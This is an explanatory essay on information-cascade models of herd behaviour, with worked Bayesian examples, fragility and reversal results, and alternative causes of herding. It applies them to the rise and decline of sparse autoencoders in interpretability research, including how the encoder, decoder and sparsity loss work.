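# Fragile Information Cascades and Sudden Reversals in Research Topic Popularity

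## What an information cascade is, and what sparse autoencoders are

An information cascade occurs when people make the same choice regardless of their own evidence, because the choices of those before them outweigh it. Economists developed the idea in 1992 to explain why people who decide one after another so often agree, sometimes on the wrong thing, and why a little new information can then end the agreement. Researchers have since applied it to elections, financial markets, courts and animal behaviour.

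Scientists also look at what their peers are studying before they choose a topic. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) includes academics who work on a topic because it is "hot" among its examples of people influenced by others' choices. One hot topic in AI safety has been the sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding readable concepts inside a neural network. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was pulling back from work on the tool. Explaining that retreat as a broken cascade requires a clear account of what would count as a cascade and what the tool does.

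### When copying becomes the sensible choice

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of an author who submits a paper to one journal after another. The first journal's referee reads the paper and forms an impression of it. That impression is a private signal, meaning imperfect evidence that only one person sees. Suppose the impression is bad and the referee rejects the paper. The author then tries a second journal, whose referee hears about the rejection. The second referee hasn't seen the first one's notes, but the rejection suggests they were unfavorable, which should push a doubtful referee towards rejecting the paper too. A third referee who hears about both rejections has even more reason to reject it.

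The two-signal model in the same paper shows when the clues from earlier decisions outweigh anything the next referee could find by reading. Suppose half of all submissions are good and a referee's impression is correct 70 percent of the time. The first referee has only an impression to go on, and rejects a submission that looks bad. If it also looks bad to the second referee, they reject it too. If it looks good to them, their impression and the earlier rejection cancel out, leaving even odds that the submission is good, and they may as well toss a coin.

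The first referee rejects a bad paper with probability 0.7. The second rejects it with probability 0.85, either by disliking it (0.7) or by liking it and having the coin come up "reject" (half of 0.3). A bad paper therefore gets two rejections with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.60. For a good paper, the same reasoning gives 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.20. A third referee who sees two rejections should therefore put the chance that the paper is bad at about 75 percent before reading it. A good impression lowers that chance to 57 percent, so the referee should still reject the paper, and a bad impression would only strengthen the case for rejection. The cascade begins here because the third referee's verdict no longer depends on their own reading.

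The fourth referee hears of three rejections but can work out that the third referee would have rejected the paper whatever they thought of it, so the third rejection carries no information. The fourth referee's starting estimate is therefore still 75 percent, and so is the fortieth's. Economists call this estimate the social belief. It is the probability that a choice is right, judged only from others' visible choices and from public signals. A public signal is imperfect evidence that everyone sees at once, such as a published check of the paper's main result. Forty rejections in a row reflect the impressions of at most two readers, which is why one modest public signal can be enough to end the run.

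Each referee makes the best use of the information available, but those who come later are worse off because they never learn what the third and fourth referees thought. In Banerjee's starker example, a hundred diners choose in turn between two restaurants, and restaurant A is the slight favourite beforehand, at 51 percent to 49. Ninety-nine diners have private signals in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first, and all hundred end up at A.

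In the example, people see what others chose but not why, which matters a good deal for science. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), compares this with a case where everyone can see earlier people's signals as well as their actions. In that case, the evidence keeps growing and people eventually settle on the right choice. Researchers are somewhere between these two cases. They share signals by publishing experiments, but they also see many choices without the reasons behind them, such as who has joined which team and what new students are working on, and they hear little about the projects that people quietly dropped.

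The referee case also differs from the choice of a research topic because a single acceptance ends the process, so only rejection can cascade. With a research topic, enthusiasm can cascade too.

### Other reasons for a crowd

A herd is any run of people making the same choice, and a cascade is one of several possible causes. (Banerjee uses "herd behaviour" for essentially what the others call a cascade.) People can also herd by learning from one another without a cascade. This happens when each person would still have chosen differently given strong enough private evidence, but nobody received any.

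Bikhchandani and colleagues started in 1992 from four older explanations of uniform behaviour, including sanctions, payoff externalities and a preference for conformity. Sanctions make people conform because deviants are punished, as they are under a dictatorship. A mild academic version would be a reviewer who marks down anything outside the current fashion. A payoff externality is a gain or loss from a choice that depends on how many others make it. Drivers keep to the right, for example, because other drivers do. Payoff externalities are common in research, where a popular method comes with free software, colleagues who can answer questions and employers who want people who know it. Adopting the method can therefore benefit even someone who thinks it mediocre. Some people also simply like to do as others do, and the 1992 paper gives bell-bottom jeans as an example.

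The remaining explanation, often the best one in science, is that people agree because they have seen the same good evidence. In the 1992 paper, this comes under communication, which should lead a group towards the right answer if people can pass on what they know credibly and without expense or effort. Chemists who all accept the periodic table, for example, are not in a cascade. Banerjee also distinguishes the case of people who work for somebody else and may copy their peers to look competent to an employer or funder, whatever they privately believe.

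These causes often act together, and they look the same from outside because an observer sees only many people doing one thing. The difference appears later, in how easily the herd breaks. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that a herd sustained by sanctions, payoff externalities or a taste for conformity becomes harder to break as it grows. A herd that rests on good evidence should give way only to better evidence, whereas a cascade can be fragile even when it is very large.

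### Looking inside a neural network

Sparse autoencoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. The field exists because engineers design the process that trains a network but not the resulting mechanisms, which they mostly do not understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding these mechanisms as being able to use knowledge of them to predict what the network will do or to achieve another practical goal. Such goals include monitoring a running system for signs of dangerous reasoning and changing its behaviour by editing its internals.

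A sparse autoencoder takes a language model's internal activity as its input. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. The list has 512 or 1,024 entries in the two small models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. We can picture each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. A common working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so the further the arrow reaches in the "French text" direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as French.

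If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, the simplest tool is a linear probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect a given property. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Researchers label each text in a set 1 or 0, for example according to whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". They run the model on every text and record its activity at the last word or word fragment as a list of numbers. Then they fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for the texts labelled 1 and low for the rest. The probe computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the recorded activity, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant that sets the threshold.

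Probes take little compute to train, but they have two well-known limits. Someone has to think of the concept first and label examples of it. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the model's activity, not that the model uses it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to list the concepts in a neural network without naming any of them first. Looking at what each neuron responds to works badly, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by having unrelated concepts share neurons, provided that each concept comes up rarely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) illustrates this with very small networks. If the hypothesis is right, older statistical techniques for splitting up a network's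 activity are bound to miss concepts, since they find at most as many directions as there are neurons, so researchers needed a method that could find more.

The method is to train a second network, only two layers deep, to rewrite the first network's activity in a longer but mostly empty form. Its first layer, the encoder, takes in the activity and produces a set of latents, which are the candidate concepts. There are more latents than there are numbers in the original list, often many times more: the autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used on one model had between roughly 16,000 and a million. On any given input nearly all of them are at zero. The second layer, the decoder, then tries to rebuild the original activity from the few that are active. In one common form:

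$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first line defines the two layers, the encoder and the decoder. The input activity is $x$. Each row of the encoder weights $W_e$ corresponds to one latent and works much like a linear probe, scoring how far $x$ points in one direction. The constants $b_e$ shift these scores up or down, and the function ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, which turns those latents off. The result is $z$, the list of latent values, where $z_i$ is the value of latent number $i$. Each column of the decoder weights $W_d$ is the direction that one latent contributes when it is active. The rebuilt activity $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its latent's value, plus a constant offset $b_d$. Cunningham and colleagues use the same weights for both layers, reasoning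 that the direction that detects a concept should also define it.

The second line is the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which training minimizes. Its first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activity and the rebuilt one. Its second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the latent values and multiplies the total by $\lambda$, a number the researcher sets. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a latent that switches on at strength 0.5 adds 0.05 to the penalty, so it lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than that. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. Shrinking every latent value and lengthening its direction to match would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers fix the length of the directions. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule, such as keeping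 only a set number of the largest latents active.

The sparsity penalty keeps few latents active because the method assumes that concepts seldom occur together. When that assumption holds, concepts can share a small space without harm. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three concepts in a two-dimensional space, along directions 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give minus one half, which ReLU turns to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the activity is identical to that of an input with none of the concepts.

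The latents have no labels after training, so a person or another language model usually reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a short label for it. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined responds mostly to apostrophes. Removing its contribution mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s", as one would expect of a latent involved in writing "let's".

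Not all latents are so tidy, and the formula doesn't require them to be. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the loss rewards faithful copies and few active latents, which does not guarantee that the latents match the structure researchers hope to recover. Careful writers therefore say "latent" rather than "feature", because "feature" assumes a match that the method has yet to establish. One way to check is to use the latents for a downstream task, a practical job defined without reference to interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests, and compare them with a baseline, a simpler method for the same job. The natural baseline is a linear probe on the raw activity.

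Before anyone has run such comparisons, other people's opinions can have a large influence. A researcher deciding whether to spend a year on sparse autoencoders could train one, read a few dozen latents and form an impression, which is a noisy private signal. The researcher could also count how many capable people had already chosen to work on them. A research topic could then lose favour quickly for either of two reasons. If most researchers relied mainly on the count, they collectively knew much less than their number suggested, and one disappointing announcement could have driven many of them away. But if most had read solid results in favour of the method, and later read solid results against it, the theory of cascades adds little to the explanation.

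## Why one public signal can break a long cascade

The referee example assumed that impressions were correct 70 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues worked out the general case in 1992, and we can use their model to calculate how much a crowd in a cascade knows and how little bad news would unsettle it. In the model, people decide one at a time whether to adopt something, such as a new research method.

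### How the cascade starts

At the outset, the method is equally likely to be good or bad. Adopting it costs 1/2 and brings a gain of 1 if it is good and nothing if it is bad, so adopting is worthwhile whenever the method is more likely to be good than bad. Each person gets one private signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is correct with probability $p > 1/2$, and errors are independent across people. As with the referees, people decide once each, see the earlier choices but not the reasons for them, and toss a coin when the chances are exactly even.

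The calculation is easier with odds, meaning the probability that the method is good divided by the probability that it is bad. The odds start at 1. By Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of that evidence if the method is good, divided by its probability if the method is bad. A favourable signal therefore multiplies the odds by $p/(1-p)$, and an unfavourable signal divides them by the same factor. When $p$ is 0.7, the factor is 7/3, or about 2.33.

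The first person's adoption is worth one full favourable signal to everyone who sees it. A second adoption is weaker evidence, because it might have come from the coin. It has probability $p + (1-p)/2$, or $(1+p)/2$, if the method is good, and $(1-p) + p/2$, or $(2-p)/2$, if it is bad. Two adoptions in a row bring the odds to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1+p}{2-p}$$

With $p$ at 0.7 this is about 3.05, which corresponds to a social belief of 0.753, matching the third referee's 75 percent.

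If the third person gets an unfavourable signal, it cancels the first factor and leaves the second, $(1+p)/(2-p)$, which is more than 1 for any $p$ above 1/2. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, Ohio State University's lecture notes on the 1992 paper, converts this to a probability of $(1+p)/3$. With $p$ at 0.7, this is 0.567, as it was for the third referee, and a cascade has begun.

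If the second person had rejected instead, everyone could infer that the first two signals were opposites, and the third person would be in the same position as the first. So only the lead of adoptions over rejections matters. A lead of two starts a cascade of adoption, and a deficit of two starts a cascade of rejection. The lecture notes compare this to deuce in tennis, where play continues until someone is two points ahead.

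A cascade usually starts early. The chance that a pair of people make opposite choices is $p(1-p)$, which is 21 percent when $p$ is 0.7. The chance that no cascade has started after four people is about 4 percent, and after ten it is about 1 in 2,500. On average, two and a half people decide before the cascade begins.

### Why the thousandth follower adds nothing

Like the later referees, everyone from the third person on would make the same choice with either signal, so their adoptions don't change the odds. The social belief is still 0.753 when the thousandth person decides.

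It could easily be a belief in the wrong thing. Each split puts the process back at the beginning, so however long a cascade takes to start, it is right with the same probability, 75 percent. In general that probability is

$$\frac{p(1+p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

About a quarter of cascades are therefore wrong. Someone deciding alone would be right 70 percent of the time, so watching other people improves the thousandth person's accuracy by only five percentage points.

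A crowd does far better when its members can see each other's signals. Suppose a hundred people who can read each other's notes are deciding about a good method. Typically about 70 signals will be favourable and 30 unfavourable. That surplus of 40 puts the odds that the method is good at 2.33 to the 40th power, or around 500 trillion to one. One more unfavourable signal would divide the odds by 2.33, which would make no noticeable difference. Even if an unlucky crowd's signals split 55 to 45, the odds would be almost 5,000 to one, and another unfavourable signal would lower the crowd's confidence only from 99.98 percent to 99.95.

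The two crowds can look identical from outside, with a hundred people all using the method. They differ in depth, the amount of contrary evidence needed to make people use their own signals again. Depth tends to grow with the crowd when signals are visible, but in this cascade it is the same after a thousand people as after two.

The order in which people decide also matters much more in a cascade. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that two favourable signals followed by two unfavourable ones can lead everyone to adopt, while the same four signals in the opposite order can lead everyone to reject. People who could see all four signals would consider the evidence evenly balanced.

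### How little news it takes

Result 3 of the 1992 paper is that a public signal can break a long-lasting cascade even if it is less informative than one person's private signal. In the proof, everyone can work out that the cascade started either because the first two people both had favourable signals, or because only the first did and the second tossed a coin.

Suppose a public signal, very slightly less accurate than a private one, now comes out against the method, and the next person to decide also has an unfavourable private signal. If the cascade began with two favourable signals, the two unfavourable ones almost cancel them. If it began with only one, the unfavourable evidence clearly outweighs the favourable. The next person can't rule out the coin toss, so on balance they should reject. With a favourable private signal they would adopt, so the cascade has broken because their choice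 depends on their own evidence again.

A contrary public signal of accuracy $q$ divides the odds by $q/(1-q)$. The next person's own unfavourable signal, as before, leaves only a factor of $(1+p)/(2-p)$ for the public signal to overcome, so the cascade breaks when $q$ is greater than $(1+p)/3$. This threshold is below $p$ whenever $p$ is above 1/2. If private signals are right 70 percent of the time, the public signal needs to be right only about 57 percent of the time.

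This depends on the assumption that people flip a coin when they are indifferent between adopting and rejecting. *Does Public Information Help Social Learning* (Zhang, 2023) assumes instead that indifferent people follow their own signal. The second adoption is then as informative as the first, and a public signal weaker than a private one can't break the cascade. In *Action Volatility in a Changing World* (Huang, 2022), indifferent people copy the person before them. Applied to the 1992 setting, that rule would start a cascade after a single choice, and any contrary public signal more accurate than a guess would break it. With $p$ at 0.7, the three rules compare as follows.

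| What people do when torn | Social belief in the cascade | Accuracy of contrary news that breaks it | Accuracy that makes everyone switch at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.75 | above 0.57 | above 0.88 |
| Follow their own signal | 0.84 | 0.70 or more | above 0.93 |
| Copy the last person | 0.70 | anything above 0.50 | above 0.84 |

So the "weaker than one person's signal" part of Result 3 comes partly from how the model handles ties. The more important part, that the news never has to be better than what one person knows, however many people have joined, holds under all three rules. Bikhchandani and colleagues later defined a cascade as fragile if a public signal of the same quality as a private one could break it, and all three versions meet that definition.

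A latecomer with better information can break a cascade, just as news can. In the coin-toss version, someone whose private signal is right 80 percent of the time would trust it over a social belief of 0.753. If that person rejected the method, and everyone knew how accurate their signal was, the social belief would fall to about 0.43 and the cascade would end.

The crowd does worse, though, if the expert goes first. Suppose the first person's signal is right 72 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time. The second person should defer to the first, and so should everyone after that. The cascade then rests on one signal. The crowd is right 72 percent of the time instead of 75, and contrary public news that was right only 53 percent of the time would break the cascade. Some courts seem to have understood the danger. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their reviews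 that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior, and that some modern courts, including the US Navy's, do something similar. In research, by contrast, the best-known group often moves first.

### The parallel model of 1992

Banerjee independently reached much the same idea with a rather different model. The options are all the points on a line, and only one yields a return. Some people have no signal. The others know that their signal is either exactly right or pure noise, but not which. Once the first two people have picked the same point, the third should normally pick it too, even with a signal for a different point. (The exceptions are when the first two picked the default point, which people without a signal choose when they have nobody to follow, and when the third person's signal matches an earlier choice.) The first person must have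 had a signal, and it was as likely to be right as the third person's. The second person may have had no signal and copied the first, so the second choice adds only a little support, much as the coin toss weakens the second adoption in the other model.

Banerjee is mainly concerned that copying harms the people who choose later. One remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices. Banerjee also discusses volatility, but mostly in the sense that the crowd might form around a different choice if the same situation arose again.

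Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch emphasized fragility and named it as the conceptual difference between their paper and Banerjee's. They wanted to explain change as well as conformity. One of their examples is cohabitation by unmarried couples, which was scandalous in the United States in the 1950s and hardly noticed by the 1980s. Sanctions and payoff externalities can explain a shift like that only if society already happens to be near a tipping point. In a cascade, society reaches such a point by itself, because people stop using their own evidence as soon as the earlier choices narrowly outweigh it.

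### Breaking a cascade is not the same as reversing it

Result 3 establishes only that the cascade shatters, meaning that people go back to using their own signals after the news. The herd reverses only if people then converge on the opposite choice, and they may well not.

In the coin-toss model with $p$ at 0.7, one contrary public signal of accuracy 0.7 interrupts the cascade even after a thousand people have adopted the method. The social belief falls from 0.753 to 0.567, which still slightly favours the method, but the next person follows their own signal. If it is favourable, they adopt, the social belief returns to 0.753, and the cascade resumes. If it is unfavourable, they reject, and the belief falls to 0.36.

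When the belief is 0.36, people still follow their own signals. An adoption would raise it to 0.567, and a second rejection would lower it to 0.19. From 0.19, even a favourable signal only raises the belief to 0.36, so everyone after that rejects and the herd has reversed. From 0.567, one more adoption restores the old cascade, while it takes two net rejections to start the new one.

Let $d$ be the chance that a person's signal is unfavourable, and $R$ the chance that the herd ends up reversing. It reverses straight away if the next two people both reject, which has probability $d^2$. If one rejects and the next adopts, which has probability $d(1-d)$, everything is back to where it was just after the news. So $R = d^2 + d(1-d)R$, which gives

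$$R = \frac{d^2}{1 - d(1-d)}$$

If the method is bad, $d$ is 0.7 and the herd reverses 62 percent of the time. If the method is good, $d$ is 0.3 and the herd reverses 11 percent of the time. The public signal is therefore useful as well as disruptive, because it reverses wrong herds far more often than right ones. An onlooker who doesn't know whether the method is good should weight the two figures by the social belief after the news, which gives a one in three chance that bad news as informative as one person's evidence will reverse the herd. Otherwise, the herd returns to its earlier choice.

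Either way, on average only about two people act on their own signals before a new cascade forms, so a few newcomers can turn round a herd of a thousand. For an immediate reversal, in which the next person rejects regardless of their own signal, the public news must be right about 88 percent of the time. That is equivalent to between two and three private signals, which is much more than Result 3 requires but still very little compared with a crowd of a thousand.

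The model doesn't fully match a research field because each person in it decides only once. The first thousand adopters never reconsider, so a reversal changes only what newcomers do. Researchers can drop a topic they have already taken up, so bad news could shrink a real field, whereas in the model it would only stop the herd from growing. How fast the field shrank would depend on factors the model leaves out, such as how hard it is to switch topics.

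### When more news keeps coming

A single public signal of accuracy 0.7, arriving after the cascade has formed, raises the share of herds on the right choice from 75 percent to about 83 percent. Proposition 3 of the 1992 paper shows that people eventually settle on the correct choice if there is always at least some minimum chance that new public evidence will appear before the next person chooses. The proof relies on the law of large numbers, since enough independent public tests will reveal the truth even if private signals never do.

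"Eventually" could be a very long time, and the 1992 paper calls the result only moderate grounds for optimism. The paper therefore calculates how likely the cascade is to be correct by the thousandth person if public signals as accurate as private ones are released occasionally. With $p$ at 0.75, the probability is 0.81 with no public releases, 0.86 with an average of one release per thousand people, and 0.98 with an average of ten.

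Public releases also make the herd harder to break. With $p$ at 0.65 and ten releases per thousand people, the evidence people can infer by the end favours the right choice by an average of 4.6 signals. In the running example with $p$ at 0.7, one favourable public signal during a cascade lifts the social belief from 0.753 to 0.88. An equally good unfavourable signal would then return it to 0.753, and everyone would keep adopting. Only a second unfavourable signal would dissolve the herd. In this model, a popular method's robustness depends on how many public tests it has passed, not on how many people use it.

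That lesson is the more useful of the two for research topics, but Proposition 3 assumes that each release is independent. Five evaluations that share a flawed dataset don't meet this assumption, and together they provide much less evidence than five independent tests.

The effect of public news also depends on when it arrives. Once a cascade is under way, news can only help on average, because people have already stopped revealing their private information. Before a cascade forms, it can do harm. Zhang shows that, when people who are torn follow their own signal, releasing a public signal weaker than a private one never improves the long-run outcome and usually makes it worse. If $p$ is 0.7 and a public signal of accuracy 0.6 comes out before anyone has chosen, the chance that the crowd ends up right drops from 84 percent to 78. The weak signal favors one option from the start, so a cascade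 toward that option needs less private evidence.

The 1992 paper has a similar result for a slightly richer model with three possible private signals. A public signal that is right only 51 percent of the time changes how the first person acts on a middling private signal, so their choice reveals less about that signal. This lowers the second person's expected gain from 0.0425 to 0.031. Unreliable early news about a new method could harm a young field in the same way, even when the news is honest and everyone interprets it correctly.

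### Fads, or changing course without any news

People may also change course when nobody has published anything, because they know that the best method of two years ago may no longer be the best. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this uncertainty to build a separate account of fads, in which the mere possibility that the best choice has changed can break a cascade.

In the example, private signals are right 90 percent of the time. After the hundredth person has chosen, there is a 10 percent chance that the method's value is redrawn, with good and bad again equally likely. Half of all redraws would give the same value as before, so the chance that the value has changed is 5 percent, and nobody sees whether it has.

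By then a cascade is almost certainly in progress. If it is a cascade of adoption, the social belief is 0.94. The possible redraw lowers this to just under 0.896. This small drop takes the belief below 0.9, the accuracy of a private signal, so person 101 trusts their own signal over the crowd. If that signal is unfavourable, they reject, and if person 102 also gets an unfavourable signal, everyone after that rejects too.

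The chance that the next two signals both go against the crowd is 9.35 percent, which is 87 percent higher than the 5 percent chance of a real change. Bikhchandani and colleagues give this figure as a lower bound on the chance of a reversal, because the crowd can also reverse after a longer run of mixed signals. Including those cases brings the total to about 10 percent, so behaviour changes roughly twice as often as the facts do.

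Only about one reversal in ten abandons a method that is good at the time, although the 1992 paper describes these shifts as seemingly whimsical. In about half of the reversals, the original cascade was wrong all along, and the doubt gave people a chance to find out. In about four in ten, the method had become bad.

The outcome also depends on the numbers chosen. With private signals that are right 70 percent of the time, the same 10 percent chance of a redraw lowers the social belief only from 0.753 to 0.728, which is still above 0.7, so the cascade continues. The chance of a redraw would have to be about 21 percent to break it. A vague sense that conditions may have changed is therefore not always enough to break a cascade, at least if the doubt arises only once.

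No cascade can last if the right choice might change before every decision. Huang studies a world in which this chance is small, a setting that the economists Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith introduced in 1998. Earlier choices become less informative over time, as old restaurant reviews do. Suppose the right choice flips once every 100 decisions on average and private signals are right 80 percent of the time. If the first two people agree, the next 18 copy them regardless of their own signals. The evidence behind the cascade has then faded enough for the next person's private signal to overturn it.

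Huang proves that, in the long run, people's choices in such a world change less often than their private signals but more often than the right choice does. With the figures above, signals change about once every three decisions, people's choices at least once every 44, and the right choice once every 100. Everyone in the model reasons correctly, and nobody gains by following a fashion.

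## When herds are hard to break, and how to tell a cascade from other causes

The 1992 fragility result assumes that private signals are never very strong, that the choice is yes or no, and that everyone understands how much copying has gone on. It also assumes that people care only about choosing correctly, not about having company or looking competent. If any of these assumptions is false, a herd may correct itself or become harder to break as it grows.

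### When one dissenter knows a great deal

In the coin-toss model with $p$ at 0.7, nobody ever has a private signal strong enough to go against the cascade. Smith and Sørensen (2000) show in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, however rarely, people eventually settle on the right choice.

A distribution used in the 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrates this. Each person's signal is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the method is good given that signal alone. If the method is good, the density of signals is $2s$, so high values are common. If it is bad, the density is $2 - 2s$, so low values are common. Each adoption in an unbroken run then adds exactly 2 to the odds that the method is good. Nine adoptions take the odds from 1 to 19, a social belief of 95 percent. Even late adoptions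 carry a little information, because the adopter could have had a signal low enough to make them reject the method.

The tenth person rejects only if their signal is below 0.05. This happens 9.75 percent of the time if the method is bad and 0.25 percent of the time if it is good, so a rejection divides the odds that the method is good by 39 and lowers the social belief from 95 percent to 33 percent. After a thousand adoptions the belief is 99.95 percent, and a single rejection still lowers it to 33 percent, because only someone with extraordinary evidence would go against such a large crowd. An ordinary public signal, right 70 percent of the time, would lower the odds only from about 2,000 to 1 to 860 to 1.

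Other people have to believe that the dissenter had good reasons, though. Ohio State University's *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, raises the possibility that someone who breaks from a herd is simply irrational. Suppose 1 percent of people reject everything, whatever their evidence. The tenth person's rejection then lowers belief in the method only to 69 percent. After a thousand adoptions, a rejection barely changes that belief, since even if the method is bad, the dissenter is about ten times more likely to be one of these eccentrics than to have strong enough evidence. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing what they found.

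Learning may also take a very long time. If the method is bad, the first ten people all adopt it about 3 percent of the time. A few such herds last so long that the average wait for the first rejection is infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish extremely rare strong signals from none.

The difficulty of getting evidence may matter more in practice. If getting a private signal takes any effort or money in the yes-or-no model, the second person never gets one, since at best it would cancel out the first person's choice. Everyone then copies the first person. In machine learning, getting a private signal can take months of work, so a crowd may have even less evidence behind it than the coin-toss model implies.

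### Yes-or-no choices and graded ones

Suppose people want the share of their time they give a method to match the probability that it is good, and each gets a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The first person's signal is favourable, so they give the method 70 percent of their time. The second person gives it 84 percent if their signal is favourable and 50 percent if it is not, so the third person can infer the second person's signal from their choice. No cascade forms, and evidence accumulates as if everyone had shared their signals.

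A few extra options don't always help. In an example from the 2021 review, the truth is either 0 or 1, people can choose 0, 1/2 or 1, and their loss is the squared distance between their choice and the truth. Following a signal that is right 70 percent of the time to one of the extremes gives an average loss of 0.3, while choosing the middle gives 0.25. The first person therefore picks the middle whatever their signal, and so does everyone else. With five options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if signals are right only 51 percent of the time, going from three options to 49 brings no improvement.

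Finer choices also make it harder for everyone to end up at the wrong extreme, because people must be surer before they all choose an extreme regardless of their own evidence. Eyster and Rabin (2010) derive an upper limit on how often rational people can all end up at the wrong extreme. If the strongest contrary signal anyone can receive is 95 percent reliable, the limit is about 5 percent with two options and about 1 percent with four.

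Research choices are partly graded, since a laboratory can put one person on a method or twenty. But taking a job or choosing a thesis topic is nearly all or nothing, and outsiders often see only whether a group works on something. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, also argue that graded choices don't rule out herds once people can decide when to act. Waiting lets people learn from others, and in one model of this kind in the 2021 review, everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, then all the others follow at once based on that one signal.

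### Followers who mistake copying for evidence

A rational observer of Banerjee's hundred diners would know that most of them were copying. Eyster and Rabin ask what happens if people instead assume that each diner acted on private evidence alone. The first two people behave as rational people would. The third counts the first person's signal twice, once from the first person's choice and once from the second's, which already took it into account. The fourth person counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times.

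This mistake makes a herd hard to break. After ten adoptions in the running example, a rational observer puts the odds that the method is good at about 3 to 1. A naive observer counts ten favourable signals and puts them at nearly 4,800 to 1. Bringing the naive observer's odds back to even would take nine unfavourable public signals, each as informative as a private one, plus an unfavourable private signal of the observer's own. After a thousand adoptions, it would take 999 such public signals plus the private one.

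Naive herds are also wrong with more confidence. With even odds at the start, the chance that a rational person becomes 99 percent sure of something false is at most about 1 percent. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, which use the same distribution of signals as the dissenter example and let people choose any point on a scale, naive people end up completely sure of the wrong answer about 11 percent of the time. (Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, found a gap in the proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty, and repaired it without changing the result.)

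New evidence doesn't necessarily correct a herd's mistake. Eyster and Rabin also consider three people who take turns acting forever, each receiving a new private signal before every turn. Any of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but together they may become sure of the wrong answer. This is closer to research than the model in which each person acts only once, because researchers on a popular topic keep running experiments while watching one another.

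Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) think it unrealistic to expect people to discount redundant choices fully, and people in some laboratory experiments do trust long herds too much. But people can also trust herds too little. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Aislinn Bohren in which some people decide without seeing anyone else's choice. The others become certain of whichever option is ahead if they badly underestimate how much copying goes on. If they badly overestimate it, they dismiss even long herds and can change their minds repeatedly in response to a few independent dissenters. A field that is quick to call every popular topic hype could be unstable for this reason.

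### Shared tools and careers

Payoff externalities can hold a herd together even when nobody is mistaken. In the 1992 model, adopting a bad method brings a net loss of 1/2. Suppose each earlier adopter adds 0.01 to the value of adopting. Once more than fifty people have adopted the method, the added value exceeds the loss, and the next person should adopt it even if everyone knows it is bad. No news about its quality can then break the herd. Neill (2005), in *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*, gives the QWERTY keyboard as an example of this lock-in.

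*Herding with and without payoff externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2007) shows the effect in an internet experiment. People in groups of twenty chose in turn between two investments, and each person had a private tip that was right 60 percent of the time. In the basic version, the choices changed direction often, with an average of about ten runs of identical choices per group. When people also received a bonus for every group member who chose as they did, worth a tenth of the prize for a correct choice, the average fell to 4.5 runs, although only six groups played this version. When people instead had to pay a smaller amount for each predecessor who had made the same choice, the average was 10.4, slightly above the basic version. Crowding in research could act like this payment, because a popular topic brings a greater risk of being beaten to a result.

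Drehmann and colleagues also tested a bonus that participants earned only when later participants copied them, which they compare to a scientist choosing a topic with citations in mind. The bonus made no significant difference to how evenly groups split, perhaps because people considered the earlier choices they could see but not how others might choose later.

When researchers can leave a topic, their departures may also set off the same feedback in reverse. Each departure makes the topic's tools and community a little worse for those who stay, so a herd that has withstood a lot of bad news could still collapse quickly once enough people leave. The speed of a collapse is therefore poor evidence of a cascade.

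People may also stay with the crowd to protect their careers. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart, with informative signals, or dumb, with worthless ones, and neither knows which they are. Smart managers' signals tend to agree, so if the second manager contradicts the first, observers become more inclined to think that both are dumb. The second manager may therefore copy the first's decision to invest to protect their own reputation, despite having evidence against the investment.

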